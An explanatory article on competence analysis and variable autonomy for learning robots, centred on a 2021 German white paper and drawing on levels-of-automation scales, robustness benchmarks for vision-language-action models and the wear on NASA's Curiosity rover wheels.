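# Competence analysis during missions: deciding how much autonomy a learning system may exercise

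## What does it mean to analyse a system's competence during a mission?

Competence analysis is the repeated assessment, before and during a mission, of whether a machine that has learned its job can handle the task in front of it. The result determines how much the machine does alone and how much a human does for it. For example, a rescue robot searching for survivors after an earthquake can drive across open ground by itself, without close supervision. When it reaches a row of collapsed buildings, slabs tip under its tracks, dust blocks its cameras, and the gaps are hardly wider than its body. It now needs a human to choose its route, and perhaps to steer.

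The robot is a *learning system*, a machine or program that does its task with machine-learned models and may keep learning in use. Its *mission* is one deployment with a set goal, here to search one district. The mission consists of tasks (cross the field, enter the stairwell, look for signs of life) in situations that keep changing. The *operator* is the human who supervises, advises or controls the robot, usually from a distance. Directly steering the robot's movements is called *teleoperation*, or remote control. The robot's *level of autonomy* is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting it does without a human. With *variable autonomy*, which some authors call adjustable or sliding autonomy, that level can change during the mission.

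The robot's *operating conditions* are the terrain, weather, light and other circumstances for which its makers designed and tested it. Engineers of driverless cars call these the "operational design domain". A *safe fallback* is a simple action, such as stopping, that the robot can take without help when it is not allowed to continue. The fallback matters most where no human can respond. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's interview *AI in hazardous environments*, Jürgen Beyerer, who heads the working group behind a 2021 German white paper on the subject, points out that communication may be impossible deep under water and that signal delays prevent humans from reacting in time when a robot is on another planet. Communication may also be impossible for a robot under several floors of concrete.

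### Ability, permission and confidence

*Competence* means that a system is able and permitted to do the current task in the current situation with sufficient certainty. This definition combines ability, permission and confidence, but in practice a system often has some of these without the others.

A robot's ability to cross rubble depends on physical conditions, such as whether its tracks grip the slab, but its permission to act depends on rules. Beyerer describes ethically or legally problematic situations in which a system is not allowed to decide and depends on human support, and he wants systems to have components that recognise and report such situations. Suppose the robot could lift a beam and free one person, but the lift might bring debris down on another. Even if its arm is strong enough and its plan is sound, a human must make the decision.

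Confidence is the system's own estimate of its ability, usually a number that its software computes, and it can be too high or too low. An overconfident robot drives into the stairwell and gets stuck, while an underconfident one keeps calling the operator for help it doesn't need. The operator's opinion of the robot, formed from video and telemetry, can also be wrong. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, which uses a search-and-rescue scenario much like this one, describes how a supervisor who overrates a robot may unintentionally push it past its limits. An unexpected failure may then lower the supervisor's trust so much that they later leave the robot idle on ground it could have handled.

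Robotics papers often leave permission out of their definition of competence. One, for example, uses "competency" to mean only a robot's capabilities and limitations. This narrower meaning is enough for driving through rubble, but it doesn't cover the case of the beam.

A system has a *competence deficit* when it lacks the ability or permission to do what the task demands. The purpose of the analysis is to find this gap early enough for a human to fill it.

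### Why a level fixed in advance goes wrong

Neither full autonomy nor teleoperation suits the whole mission, though fixing one level would spare designers this analysis. Under full autonomy, the robot crosses the field well and then wrecks itself in the first building. Under teleoperation, it may survive the building, but somebody has to steer it across an empty field. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment* explains that too much autonomy where a robot struggles risks damage and mission failure, while too little where it is capable gives the supervisor needless work.

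Fixing autonomy at an intermediate level does not solve the problem either. If the robot must wait for approval of every route, the operator has to approve routes even across the open field, and the robot still steers itself through the rubble, which it does badly. The harms of too much and too little autonomy are also closer in severity than they first seem. A broken robot is the more visible loss, but an operator who is steering one robot over easy ground cannot look after a second, which can delay the search for survivors.

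A team does not need competence analysis to decide when to change the level of autonomy if it can plan the change in advance. If a reliable map showed exactly where the rubble began, for example, the team could write the handover into the mission. Teams do plan some changes this way. Unplanned changes are harder, because they follow from damage to the robot, a new task or an unexpected obstacle, and the system has to check its own competence during the mission to handle them.

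### How engineers came to speak of levels

The question of what to leave to a machine predates learning systems. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that included a short list of what humans and machines each did better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints it. According to the list, humans were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what was relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

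Some entries in the human column are outdated. Hardly anyone would now choose a person over a computer for long-term storage, and the report itself warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do in future. A more serious problem here is that the list, read literally, assigns each function permanently to one performer. De Winter and Dodou recount that frustration with this led researchers to ask why a function should have only one owner when either a human or a computer could often do it acceptably. This led to the distinction between static allocation, which designers settle once, and dynamic allocation, which can change during the work.

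De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They argue that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate a function when the machine does it better than the human, and that the later, more detailed models tend to be narrow and often have been tested only in the laboratory. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) applies the question to a physical task in which a human and a robot divide the control of position and force. Comparing human and machine in this way seems right, but for the rescue robot the comparison has to be repeated for each stretch of ground, because the robot should drive in the field while the operator may need to drive in the stairwell.

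Numbering levels of automation owes much to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-off jobs on the seabed unaided. The practical solution was to let a computer take over parts of the work while a human kept doing the planning. Engineers therefore needed names for the wide range of arrangements between manual control and full automation.

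The resulting scale has ten steps. A version by the American Bureau of Shipping, which the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reproduces, runs as follows:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts.
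7. It acts and then informs the human.
8. It informs the human only on request.
9. It informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

The ladder describes well who holds the decision. At step five, for example, the robot waits if the operator does not respond, whereas at step six it goes ahead. But the ladder does not account for how hard the job is, and a single number for a whole machine hides differences between its functions and changes over time. The National Academies cite a British code of practice that allows different levels of control for different functions aboard the same ship, and an international scheme that allows one ship to pass through several degrees of autonomy in a single voyage. Some researchers reject clearly separated levels altogether. The University of Colorado Boulder's *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* reproduces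 a 2013 list by Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods that counts "clearly separated" levels among the myths, along with the idea that autonomy has only one dimension.

### Three axes instead of one

By then, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tried to add the missing dimensions. From 2003 it sponsored a working group of government laboratories, users and contractors, and *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents the results. The group argued against a single scale with the example of a washing machine, which needs no human during a wash cycle but which nobody would call highly autonomous. The framework therefore rates a system by the complexity of the missions it can perform, the complexity of their environments, and its independence from humans during those missions. "Level of autonomy" refers to this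 independence, and the other two ratings supply the context.

Each axis runs from 0 to 10, with descriptions at a few reference points. For two of the axes they look like this:

| Score | Human independence | Share of time with human interaction | Environmental complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | System works on its own and negotiates with the appropriate people | Approaching zero | Smallest margin for error, greatest change and uncertainty |
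| 7 | Human gives strategic goals; system keeps human informed | 6–35% | Highly dynamic, complex, adversarial |
| 4 | Human approves decisions and gives tactical goals | 36–65% | Dynamic but simple |
| 1 | Human decides and gives waypoints | 66–95% | Static and simple |
| 0 | Remote control | (no figure) | Static and simple |

A system can score high for independence and low for environment, or the reverse. On the field, the rescue robot might rate 7 or more for independence while its environment rates about 1. Among the buildings, the environment might rate 7 and the robot's independence only 1. Saying only that the robot "has level 7 autonomy" would be true just for the half of the mission spent on the field.

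For the environment, Huang and colleagues also propose a measure they call the solution ratio:

environmental complexity = number of possible choices ÷ number of correct choices

In the middle of a flat field every direction is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If the robot can choose among twelve headings in the rubble and only two lead anywhere useful, the ratio is 6. If no heading works, the complexity is infinite. The group noticed that the ratio misses some kinds of difficulty. A railway line and a tunnel through rubble both score 1, because each offers only one way forward and it is correct. They therefore add a scale of difficulty based on clearance. A bridge only about 5% wider than the vehicle would count as highly restrictive, and one narrower than the vehicle is beyond its physical capability. This makes the rating depend on the robot, since a large one can cross a ditch that would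 stop a small one but is too wide for some bridges the small one can cross.

The working group distrusted adding the scores on the three axes into a single total. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 add up to 15, as do 2, 5 and 8, and the group left open whether such sums mean anything. Averages can mislead within one axis too. Skilled tactical behaviour cannot make up for poor perception, so the group recommends using the lower score in such a case. The same caution applies to any estimate of competence, since an average could wrongly rate a robot with excellent motors and a blinded camera as moderately competent to enter a stairwell.

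The framework also contains an early form of the competence deficit. Huang and colleagues take it as a working assumption, without measurements, that risk grows with the difference between what a mission requires and what the system has, along any of the axes, and that some risk may remain even when the system meets every requirement. They note that all three scores may vary during a mission, but they typically use the levels in a nominal sense, to characterise a system or a task, and list the treatment of moment-to-moment values as an open issue. The framework therefore helps a team describe the field and the rubble, but gives the robot no way to detect that it has moved from one to the other.

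### Assessment before and during the mission

A team can assess competence before the robot sets off. The robot's software runs the task many times in simulation, or draws on records of similar missions, to estimate how well the mission will go. This helps the team decide whether to send the robot and at which level of autonomy to start. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment* calls this *a priori* assessment and explains that it covers only what the model contained at the time. If debris falls, a new obstacle appears or the task changes, the estimate becomes outdated while the robot is still acting on it.

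Assessment during the mission, or *in situ*, uses the conditions the robot is currently encountering. Repeating the full forecast every few seconds wastes computing power when nothing has changed, and for some systems the forecast takes too much computation to repeat at all. Software that learns to recognise bad behaviour needs examples of it, and rescue teams cannot easily collect many examples of robots failing in collapsed buildings. Monitoring the robot's health requires fewer resources, but it does not establish whether the robot will complete its task. A robot with a slipping track may still reach the stairwell on time. As a compromise, the paper proposes continuously comparing incoming observations with the model's predictions and redoing the forecast only when they diverge.

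### Who starts a change of level

When an assessment suggests that the level of autonomy is wrong, the system or its supervisor has to change it. Researchers call an arrangement robot-initiative when the system starts the change, human-initiative when the supervisor does, and mixed-initiative when either can.

Human initiative depends on the operator noticing a problem in time. Beyerer doubts that even an experienced operator always can, and adds that operators find it hard to judge how learning has altered a system's competence. Robot initiative depends on the robot assessing itself correctly, because a robot with misplaced confidence will not call for help. Mixed initiative lets each side catch what the other missed, but it needs a rule for disagreements. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's interview, Beyerer gives part of that rule, saying that humans must always be able to take control when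 they think it necessary. Whether a robot should also be able to refuse to continue, or to take autonomy back without asking, is a separate design choice.

A system's competence can rise during a mission as well as fall, because unplanned events can make the mission easier than expected. If the system reports only drops in competence, the operator will keep doing work the system could do itself. The rescue robot may come out of the rubble into a paved courtyard where it can drive itself again, while the operator keeps steering because the display has not changed.

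## How does the 2021 German proposal tie autonomy to competence?

*Kompetent im Einsatz* ("competent in use"), a 2021 white paper, proposes that a robot should keep checking its own competence throughout a mission, and that a human should do more of the work whenever that competence falls short. The example of the rescue robot that crosses open ground and then meets collapsed buildings comes from this paper. Beyerer wrote it with Thomas Deserno, Sirko Straube, Igor Tchouchenkov and Armin Wedler as part of a working group on "hostile-to-life environments" at Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network that Germany's research ministry launched in 2017. The group considered only civilian uses.

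### The environments and the rule

The group considers a place hostile if it strains or endangers people. Contaminated ground and great heights wear people down more the longer they stay. Space and deep water require special equipment, and a building about to collapse is too dangerous for anyone to enter.

Such places are hard for a robot because they are irregular. Road traffic mostly follows rules, and a factory's operators control what happens inside it, so designers there often choose one level of autonomy, or two or three to switch between, before the machine goes into use. In a disaster area, designers know far less in advance. Extreme events may happen only once, there is rarely a good model of the terrain, and a technician can't easily reach the robot to free it. However, there is usually much less traffic than on a road.

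The need for autonomy varies even among hostile environments. A robot working on the sea floor without a cable can hardly communicate, so it needs broad skills and must handle problems alone. In a rescue, where speed matters most and people are nearby, the robot may only need to do a few well-defined parts of the job by itself.

Beyerer and his co-authors derive one rule for all these cases, which Beyerer's *Competent in use*, the official English summary, states as "as much autonomy as possible – only as much human intervention as necessary". One reason is safety, since a robot that can finish the job alone spares a person from going in. The other reason is that operators have limited attention. If several robots are searching a large building for injured people and each needs close supervision, the number of operators limits the number of robots.

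The rule applies only once people have settled the ethical and legal limits and built them into the words "possible" and "necessary". Two people could both accept the rule and still disagree about whether a robot may lift a beam off a trapped survivor, because the rule doesn't specify what is possible within those limits. It does set a default, which is that a robot should act alone wherever it is able and permitted to.

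### Four components

To follow the rule, a robot and its operator need four things that the group calls indispensable:

- a running check of whether the robot is competent for its current task
- a running check for ethically problematic situations and decisions
- a running check for situations that raise legal questions
- a component that keeps the human aware of the situation, so that they can take control at short notice

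The competence check belongs inside the robot because a human doing it would have to watch the robot constantly. Beyerer and his co-authors suggest that a component in the robot could continuously calculate the expected success of continuing alone, use this to determine how much help the robot needs, and then ask for it.

The proposal illustrates the ethical check with a rescue robot that finds several people in a danger zone and can't carry them all. The robot should recognise the situation and report it at once to the mission's commanders, who decide by established criteria whom it should take first. The legal check would cover matters such as privacy, property and liability, and designers would add it where they expect such problems. Some of these questions could be answered before the mission, when a certifier examines the system's insurance, liability and procedures for breaking off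 safely.

Both checks depend on the robot recognising ethical dilemmas, which it isn't allowed to solve, and the group concedes that automatic recognition of them needs thorough research. The operator can't tell a missed dilemma from the absence of one. For example, no alarm goes off if the robot picks up the nearest person because its software has registered no one else.

That is partly why the fourth component matters. The human is allowed to intervene at any time, including when they foresee an ethical or legal problem that the robot has missed, but to do so they need current information they can absorb quickly. An operator who has spent the last twenty minutes looking after another robot may have no idea where this one is.

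### The competence function

Competence in the white paper is a function of four factors:

competence = f(capabilities needed, capabilities present, options for action, current restrictions)

Competence is high when the task is easy, the robot is highly capable, many actions are open to it and few restrictions apply. It falls if any of these conditions worsens. The group first compares the difficulty of the task with the robot's capabilities. If they match, the group considers the robot's state, and then the rules on whether it may do the task at all.

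The robot's state matters because a skilled robot can still be unable to act. In the proposal's example, a robot that has mastered exploring unknown terrain gets stuck and can't free itself. Its skills are intact and the task is no harder than before, but it has no real options for action, so a human must teleoperate it.

This example is hard to reconcile with the white paper's function. The chart describes the function as *weighted*, and the explanation adds that the result does not depend on any one factor alone. Suppose each factor is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 favours autonomy, and all four count equally. The stuck robot scores 1 for an easy task, 1 for its skills, 0 for its options and 1 for the absence of restrictions. The average is 0.75, which would leave the robot largely autonomous even though it is stuck. To get the answer the group wants, a single zero has to determine the result.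 Multiplying the scores would do this, and so would taking the lowest one, as the NIST working group recommended for its own scales.

Prohibitions need the same treatment, because excellent grip and a good map don't make it any more permissible for a robot to enter a forbidden building. Calculating the expected success of carrying on alone would deal with the stuck robot, whose chances are close to zero, but not with prohibitions, since a forbidden action can be very likely to succeed. A workable version therefore seems to need both an estimate of success and a separate permission check that the estimate can't override. The group explains capabilities first, then state, then rules, and this order fits that reading better than the word "weighted" does.

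### Seven places where a task can fail

The white paper is more concrete about where a robot might notice that it needs help. It divides a task into seven steps, and for each it names the possible problem and what the robot must do to detect it:

| Step | What can go wrong | How the robot notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receiving the task | It can't understand the task | Links the task to known patterns of action and models of the environment |
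| 2. Analysing the task | The task is forbidden or beyond it | Compares the task with the criteria for permission, and capabilities needed with those present |
| 3. Planning | It can't or may not plan the task | Compares the planned end state with the goal |
| 4. Checking the plan | Some steps are impossible or forbidden | Compares the steps with the criteria for what is feasible and permitted |
| 5. Checking the preconditions | It can't understand the situation, or can't or may not start | Analyses its surroundings and its own state, and compares them with the preconditions |
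| 6. Acting | It couldn't or wasn't allowed to complete the action | Analyses surroundings and state again, compares the current state with the planned one, and checks permission |
| 7. Checking the result | It can't judge the result, or the result differs from the plan | Makes the same comparison of states and calculates the expected success of the planned actions |

(In steps 4 and 5 the German table has the word for "reliability" where the word for "permissibility", which differs by a few letters, makes better sense.)

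Suppose an operator tells the rescue robot to search the second floor of a building. At step 2, the robot compares the order with its capabilities and finds that it can climb stairs. At step 4, it finds that its planned route passes through a zone the fire service has closed, and asks for permission or another route. At step 5, standing at the bottom of the stairs, it sees that the lowest ones are missing. If it misses this, it will find out at step 6, when its measured height doesn't increase as planned.

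Problems tend to be less serious the earlier the robot detects them. At step 2 the robot has to message the operator, while at step 6 it may be lost. The table is useful because it includes a new competence check at every stage of the work and lists permission alongside ability in most rows.

From step 5 onwards, however, every comparison relies on the robot's own reading of its surroundings and its state. Dust on the camera can make damaged stairs look intact, so that the robot wrongly concludes the preconditions are met. The table covers a robot that detects it can't interpret a situation, but has no row for one that misinterprets a situation with high confidence.

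Between steps 1 and 2, once the robot has understood the order, it may also have to check that the person who gave it had the authority to do so. Because the robot's internal models can differ greatly from human ideas, the group also wants "interpreter" modules to translate the operator's commands and the robot's requests. For example, an operator couldn't use a request for help that only reported a mismatch between two state vectors.

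### From remote control to full autonomy

Once the robot has found a deficit, somebody has to choose what kind of help it gets. The white paper's chart for this adapts a scale by Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*. Their scale separates sensing, planning and acting, and each of these can belong to the human, the robot or both. Its lowest level is fully manual work, which the white paper's chart leaves out. Nine modes remain, from no competence to full competence:

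1. *Full teleoperation*: the human steers the robot directly.
2. *Assisted teleoperation*: the human steers, and the robot helps, for instance by avoiding obstacles.
3. *Step-by-step execution*: the human plans, and the robot carries out the steps.
4. *Decision support*: the robot helps to work out options, and the human chooses.
5. *Shared control on human initiative*: the robot works while the human watches and steps in when they see a need.
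6. *Shared control on robot initiative*: the robot works and asks for help when it needs it.
7. *Executive control*: the human sets a broad goal, and the robot plans and acts.
8. *Supervisory control*: the robot does the whole task under the eye of a human who can override it.
9. *Full autonomy*: the robot senses, plans and acts without a human.

The human's commands become more abstract along the same range, from control signals through scripts and subtasks to goals. With control signals, the operator moves a hand controller and the robot follows continuously. With a script, the robot carries out pre-programmed movements, controlling motion and force itself. With subtasks, the operator specifies what needs doing and watches the results. Given only a goal, the robot has to divide it into tasks, make its own decisions and deal with anomalies. For the rescue robot, the four kinds of command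 might be "left track forward", "run the stair-climbing routine", "go up to the first landing" and "search this building".

This second scale shows what the operator has to do after a change in autonomy. A drop from goals to subtasks means giving a few more instructions, whereas a drop to control signals takes both hands and the operator's full attention. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's interview, Beyerer likewise wants a system to identify both that it needs help and what kind, from confirming a decision to teleoperation.

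The group argues for continuous degrees of autonomy instead of fixed levels, but its chart has nine named modes. It explains that the continuous range always contains the discrete steps. Still, it's hard to see what lies between some neighbouring modes. Modes 5 and 6, for example, differ in who takes the initiative, and there is no obvious halfway point. A finer gradation probably comes from dividing the task, so that the robot keeps its balance autonomously while a human picks the route. This fits the group's questions for choosing a level, which include how independently the robot can and may do each subtask.

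Placing the modes on a single line also leaves out some kinds of autonomy. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) distinguish six forms. Some concern human involvement while the robot runs, one concerns human involvement beforehand, and others concern how autonomy appears in thought or movement. They also question treating "full" autonomy as the ideal. The nine modes cover human involvement during the mission, which is what an operator can change at that point, but don't cover how much people shaped the robot's behaviour in advance.

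### Is the human better at this?

So far, competence has been *absolute*, meaning whether the robot can do the task well enough. Beyerer and his co-authors add *relative* competence as an option, where the system keeps checking whether it or the human is better at the current task. They suggest going back to schemes like the Fitts list for this comparison.

Absolute and relative competence can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the robot would cross the open field successfully 99 times in 100 and a skilled operator 999 times in 1,000. By relative competence the operator should drive, even though the robot is good enough and the operator has other work. In the stairwell, the robot might succeed 6 times in 10, and an operator relying on a poor video feed only 4 times in 10. By absolute competence the robot needs help, but this operator's help would make failure more likely. The white paper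 doesn't specify which measure to apply first. It seems sensible to start with absolute competence and consider relative competence only when the robot falls short, which would also respect the rule of intervening no more than necessary.

The group makes one explicit exception, for poor communication links. If low bandwidth or long delays prevent useful intervention, it can be better to keep autonomy high even though the human is more competent, provided that robot and human together perform better that way. The group's model is spaceflight, where every mode is available if delays are only milliseconds and bandwidth is sufficient, including remote control with touch feedback. As delays grow, the modes with more direct human control become unavailable, and when delays reach hours, only full autonomy is left. The relevant competence is therefore the human's competence when working over the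 link, which may be much lower than on the spot.

This exception is hard to reconcile with the group's main statement that a lack of competence *always* means more human intervention. On Mars or under several floors of concrete, it may lead to no additional intervention. The exception also doesn't cover cases in which neither the robot nor the human is competent. A robot that can't climb the stairs and can't reach its operator should presumably stop or turn back, but the white paper mentions safe ways of breaking off a mission only in passing, as something that certifiers could examine. Ethical decisions are harder still. If the robot finds three injured people, can carry only one and has lost its link, the decision belongs to a human who can't make it. Commanders could give the robot criteria before it goes in, but they would then be making the decision in advance and leaving the robot to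 apply it.

### Who has the last word

The white paper is inconsistent about who changes the level of autonomy. It requires that systems be able to adjust their autonomy to the situation themselves, or that humans be able to do it for them. In the workflow it describes, the system proposes a suitable level and the human chooses it. Later it stresses that the human always decides whether the system can and may carry out the task.

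The 2021 German proposal keeps a human at the top for now, on the grounds that no machine is competent enough for the role and no ethical or legal framework exists for using one. In principle, according to the proposal, a more intelligent machine could supervise the robot, and a hierarchy could pass hard decisions upwards.

But requiring a human to approve every change uses some of the attention that the competence check was supposed to free. Approving a change is less work than watching all the time, though the operator still has to understand the situation each time to approve it sensibly. One way to reconcile the statements would be to let the robot reduce its own autonomy, by stopping and asking, and to require human consent before it takes autonomy back. That fits the group's account, in which the robot usually initiates reductions and the human can step in at any time. The group never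 states this explicitly, however, and handing control to someone who isn't ready doesn't necessarily make the situation safer.

The proposal's larger weakness is that nobody could have run it as it stood. It contains no weights for the factors, no formula and no experiment. The group acknowledged that most of the four components went beyond the state of research and technology, and that systems did not yet have built-in monitoring of their own competence. People judged a robot's competence from experience, with few standard criteria. The group offers six questions for choosing a level, such as which subtasks a job includes and what the robot may learn from it. A human can usually answer these questions, but they would be extremely demanding for a machine. Beyerer adds in Plattform Lernende Systeme's interview that measuring how competence changes during a mission is an unsolved research problem.

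The white paper is best read as a specification. It makes a good case that ability, condition and permission all belong in the assessment, and that the result should determine the kind of help a robot gets. Only trials could show whether robots that work this way fail fewer missions, or need fewer operators, than robots with a fixed level of autonomy.

### What the working group did next

The group has since changed its name and widened its subject. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Learning Robotic Systems* describes a remit that includes cleaning robots and wearable rehabilitation devices as well as dangerous places. Elsa Kirchner, a robotics professor at the University of Duisburg-Essen, has led the group with Beyerer since September 2022, according to DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, where she also works.

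In March 2025 the group published Beyerer and Kirchner's *KI in der Robotik* ("AI in Robotics"), which examines seven uses, from sorting waste and pruning fruit trees to gripping objects on other planets. It treats variable autonomy as a route to greater autonomy, whereas in 2021 the group saw it mainly as a way to get through a mission. The group already recognized in 2021 that each teleoperated rescue shows the robot how to solve a problem, and wanted humans to select which of these recordings were good enough to learn from. In the 2025 approach, a human first steers the robot or demonstrates a skill. The robot then learns to propose actions for approval, later acts unless the human corrects it, and finally asks the human only when it has a problem or is unsure. If it meets something too hard, it can go back to an earlier stage. Human help where the robot lacks competence thus provides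 training data that may make it competent.

Beyerer and Kirchner also propose a more definite mechanism for permission. They want robots to carry a rule-enforcement system that is independent of the AI. It checks each action against written limits, such as where the robot may go, and then releases or blocks it. Because it can block an action regardless of the learned model's output, a prohibition can't be averaged away. The system works for rules that people can write in advance, so it is well suited to keeping a robot out of a closed zone but poorly suited to choosing between injured people.

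Measuring competence has progressed much less. Beyerer and Kirchner still describe variable autonomy as a vision and call for more research on it. They write that a robot must be able to analyse whether it is still competent in a specific situation, and they refer the reader back to the 2021 white paper for how it might do so.

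## Why does a system's competence change while it is in use?

A system's competence changes during use for five main reasons: its surroundings change, the machine itself changes, the task changes, it runs out of possible actions, or it changes itself by learning. Its permission to act can also change, for instance when it rains and a driverless car is no longer legally allowed to drive.

Many of these changes work through *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use. A robot's *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into actions. Training fits the policy to a finite set of examples, and its actions tend to be sensible in situations close to those examples. Training never penalised bad actions in situations far from them, but the network still outputs movements there in the same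 format and at the same rate, so the robot can look competent until something goes wrong.

A shift doesn't always reduce competence, though. A robot arm may work just as well on a new tablecloth but fail when someone nudges its camera, so researchers measure each kind of change separately. Most of their recent figures concern *vision-language-action models*, robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The tests mostly use robot arms, often in simulation, so the numbers don't carry over to a rescue robot in rubble, but they show which kinds of change tend to reduce performance.

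### The surroundings change

Conditions such as weather and lighting make a system's competence fluctuate, according to *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019). It gives the example of a car that must tell people from objects at night in the rain. The document announced a programme on machines that assess their own competence, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, started that year.

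Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made such effects measurable for robot arms. They took LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and changed one thing at a time in seven ways. Under modest changes, success fell from 95% to below 30% in the worst cases. Newer models do better. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six released systems that all succeed on 96.5–98.1% of the unchanged tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of them, and for a model presented in *ΔWAM* (2026) that also learns to predict how the scene will change:

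| What changed | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Light | 97 | 95 | 95 | 87 |
| Background | 96 | 94 | 90 | 94 |
| Image noise | 87 | 84 | 87 | 96 |
| Wording of the instruction | 86 | 84 | 89 | 91 |
| Layout of objects | 86 | 75 | 76 | 58 |
| Arm's starting pose | 75 | 38 | 56 | 96 |
| Camera viewpoint | 71 | 64 | 40 | 61 |

The models score almost the same on the unchanged tasks but very differently on the altered ones, so a high score on familiar work is weak evidence of how well a system will cope with change. The largest drops come mostly from geometric changes. To grasp a cup, the policy has to convert a position in the image into a position in space, and moving the camera disrupts that conversion in a way that a new background doesn't. Scores also depend on the test set-up. Fei and colleagues measured 16% for an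 older model, π0, with a moved camera, while a rerun listed in *ΔWAM* reached 61%.

Changes in light look harmless in the table, partly because of the cameras. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) reports an experiment with a real robot arm in a room that became 11.5 times darker. Success across four policies changed by only −2.5 percentage points, with wide uncertainty (−23 to +19). The images darkened by only 3% in the front camera and 19% in the wrist camera, most likely because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically.

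Coloured light can reduce performance much more. *ΔWAM* reports that when π0.5 controlled a real robot moving cooking ingredients, its average progress score was 0.73 in normal light, 0.53 in red light and 0.10 in green. These figures are rough because each condition had only three trials. But in the same paper's simulated two-armed tasks, changed lighting cut π0.5's success from 78% to 50%, though it did not lower the model's performance in the table above. Certifying a policy as robust to lighting changes in general would therefore be a mistake.

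All these tests set the new conditions before the robot starts. During a mission, conditions change while the robot is working, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LIBERO-MAX*. They ran each of 8,000 simulated cases twice, with identical actions until the gripper came near an object. In one run they then changed something, such as the target's position, the camera, the light or the clutter. All fourteen policies did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 points. Even MolmoAct2, which had the highest success rate after a change, failed in 21% of the cases it had solved without one. Moving the target lowered performance most for eleven of the policies, while changes of light and visual theme generally had milder effects.

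### The machine changes

Wear, dirt and a low battery alter the robot itself. When a wheel is worn, the same motor command produces a different movement. Dirt on the lens changes the camera's image of the same scene, and a low battery shortens the distance the robot can still cover.

Sensor problems can eliminate nearly all of a system's competence. When Zhang and colleagues added noise to the camera images during a task, the success rate of one policy, Fast-WAM, fell from 43.4% to 0.3%. The effect of a displaced camera depends on which camera it is and which policy uses it, so knowing how far the camera has moved is not enough to tell how much competence the robot has lost. *RoboLab* (2026), a study of general-purpose robot policies in simulation, reports that success often required the wrist camera to stay close to its normal position, while the policies tolerated more movement of the external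 camera. In Zhang and colleagues' camera test, the same mid-task shifts reduced the success rate of a policy called X-VLA from 68.2% to 12.4% but left another, HiMem-WAM, at about 72.5%.

NASA's Mars rover Curiosity is a well-documented case of slow decline. Engineers designed its aluminium wheels to keep working with considerable damage, but the damage came faster than they expected, and in December 2013 a team of specialists began looking for the cause. NASA JPL's *Breaks Observed in Rover Wheel Treads* (2017) describes two broken treads that a routine check revealed when the rover had driven nearly 16 kilometres. Photographs from March 2026, in PetaPixel's *There’s an Even Larger Hole in the Wheel of NASA’s Mars Curiosity* (2026), show large cracks and holes in one wheel, though the rover was still driving.

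Each wheel has 19 raised treads, so one or two breaks matter little. But if enough of them snap, the inside of the wheel could loosen and touch the motor's cabling, according to IEEE Spectrum's *If Necessary, Mars Rover Curiosity Could Rip Its Own Wheels Off*. That could disable the wheel or even disturb the control of other motors.

The team adapted the way it operates the rover:

- A mission blog by NASA describes how the rover photographs its wheels every few hundred metres, so that engineers can estimate how much farther it can drive.
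- The specialists recommended where and how to drive, which IEEE Spectrum credits with slowing the damage.
- Engineers wrote an algorithm that reduces wheel wear. NASA JPL's *Marking 13 Years on Mars, NASA’s Curiosity Picks Up New Skills* reports that after 35 kilometres the wheels still had years of travel in them.
- As a last resort, the rover could tear off the damaged part of a wheel and drive on the rest. The team has practised this on Earth with a double of the rover, catching the wheel on a rock and driving with the others until the damaged part snaps off.

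This is competence analysis in practice, but humans do most of it. Engineers on Earth assess the wheels from photographs, and they have time to do this because the wheels fail over years. If a rescue robot loses a track in a stairwell, its operator does not have that much time.

### The task changes

A robot's competence may fall within seconds when an operator gives it a new task. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection, summarises earlier evaluations in which vision-language-action models succeeded at 80–90% of the tasks they had trained on and 30–60% of unfamiliar ones.

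A system can fail at a task that combines a familiar skill with a familiar object if it has not learned the two together. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which a real robot arm learned pairs of skills and objects, such as pushing a banana back by five centimetres and rotating something else. The experimenters then swapped the pairs and asked the arm to rotate the banana. Each run earned one point for handling the right object, one for the right movement and one for finishing the task. π0.5 scored 95.8% on the pairs it had learned and 38.2% on the swapped ones, which is little more than the third of the points given for choosing the right object. It usually went to the banana and pushed it back, as in training.

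The training set had only 16 demonstrations per pair, and a redesigned policy in the same paper scored 91.7% on the swapped pairs, so this weakness isn't inherent in learned policies. But it is confusing for an operator, who sees the arm reach for the correct object without hesitation.

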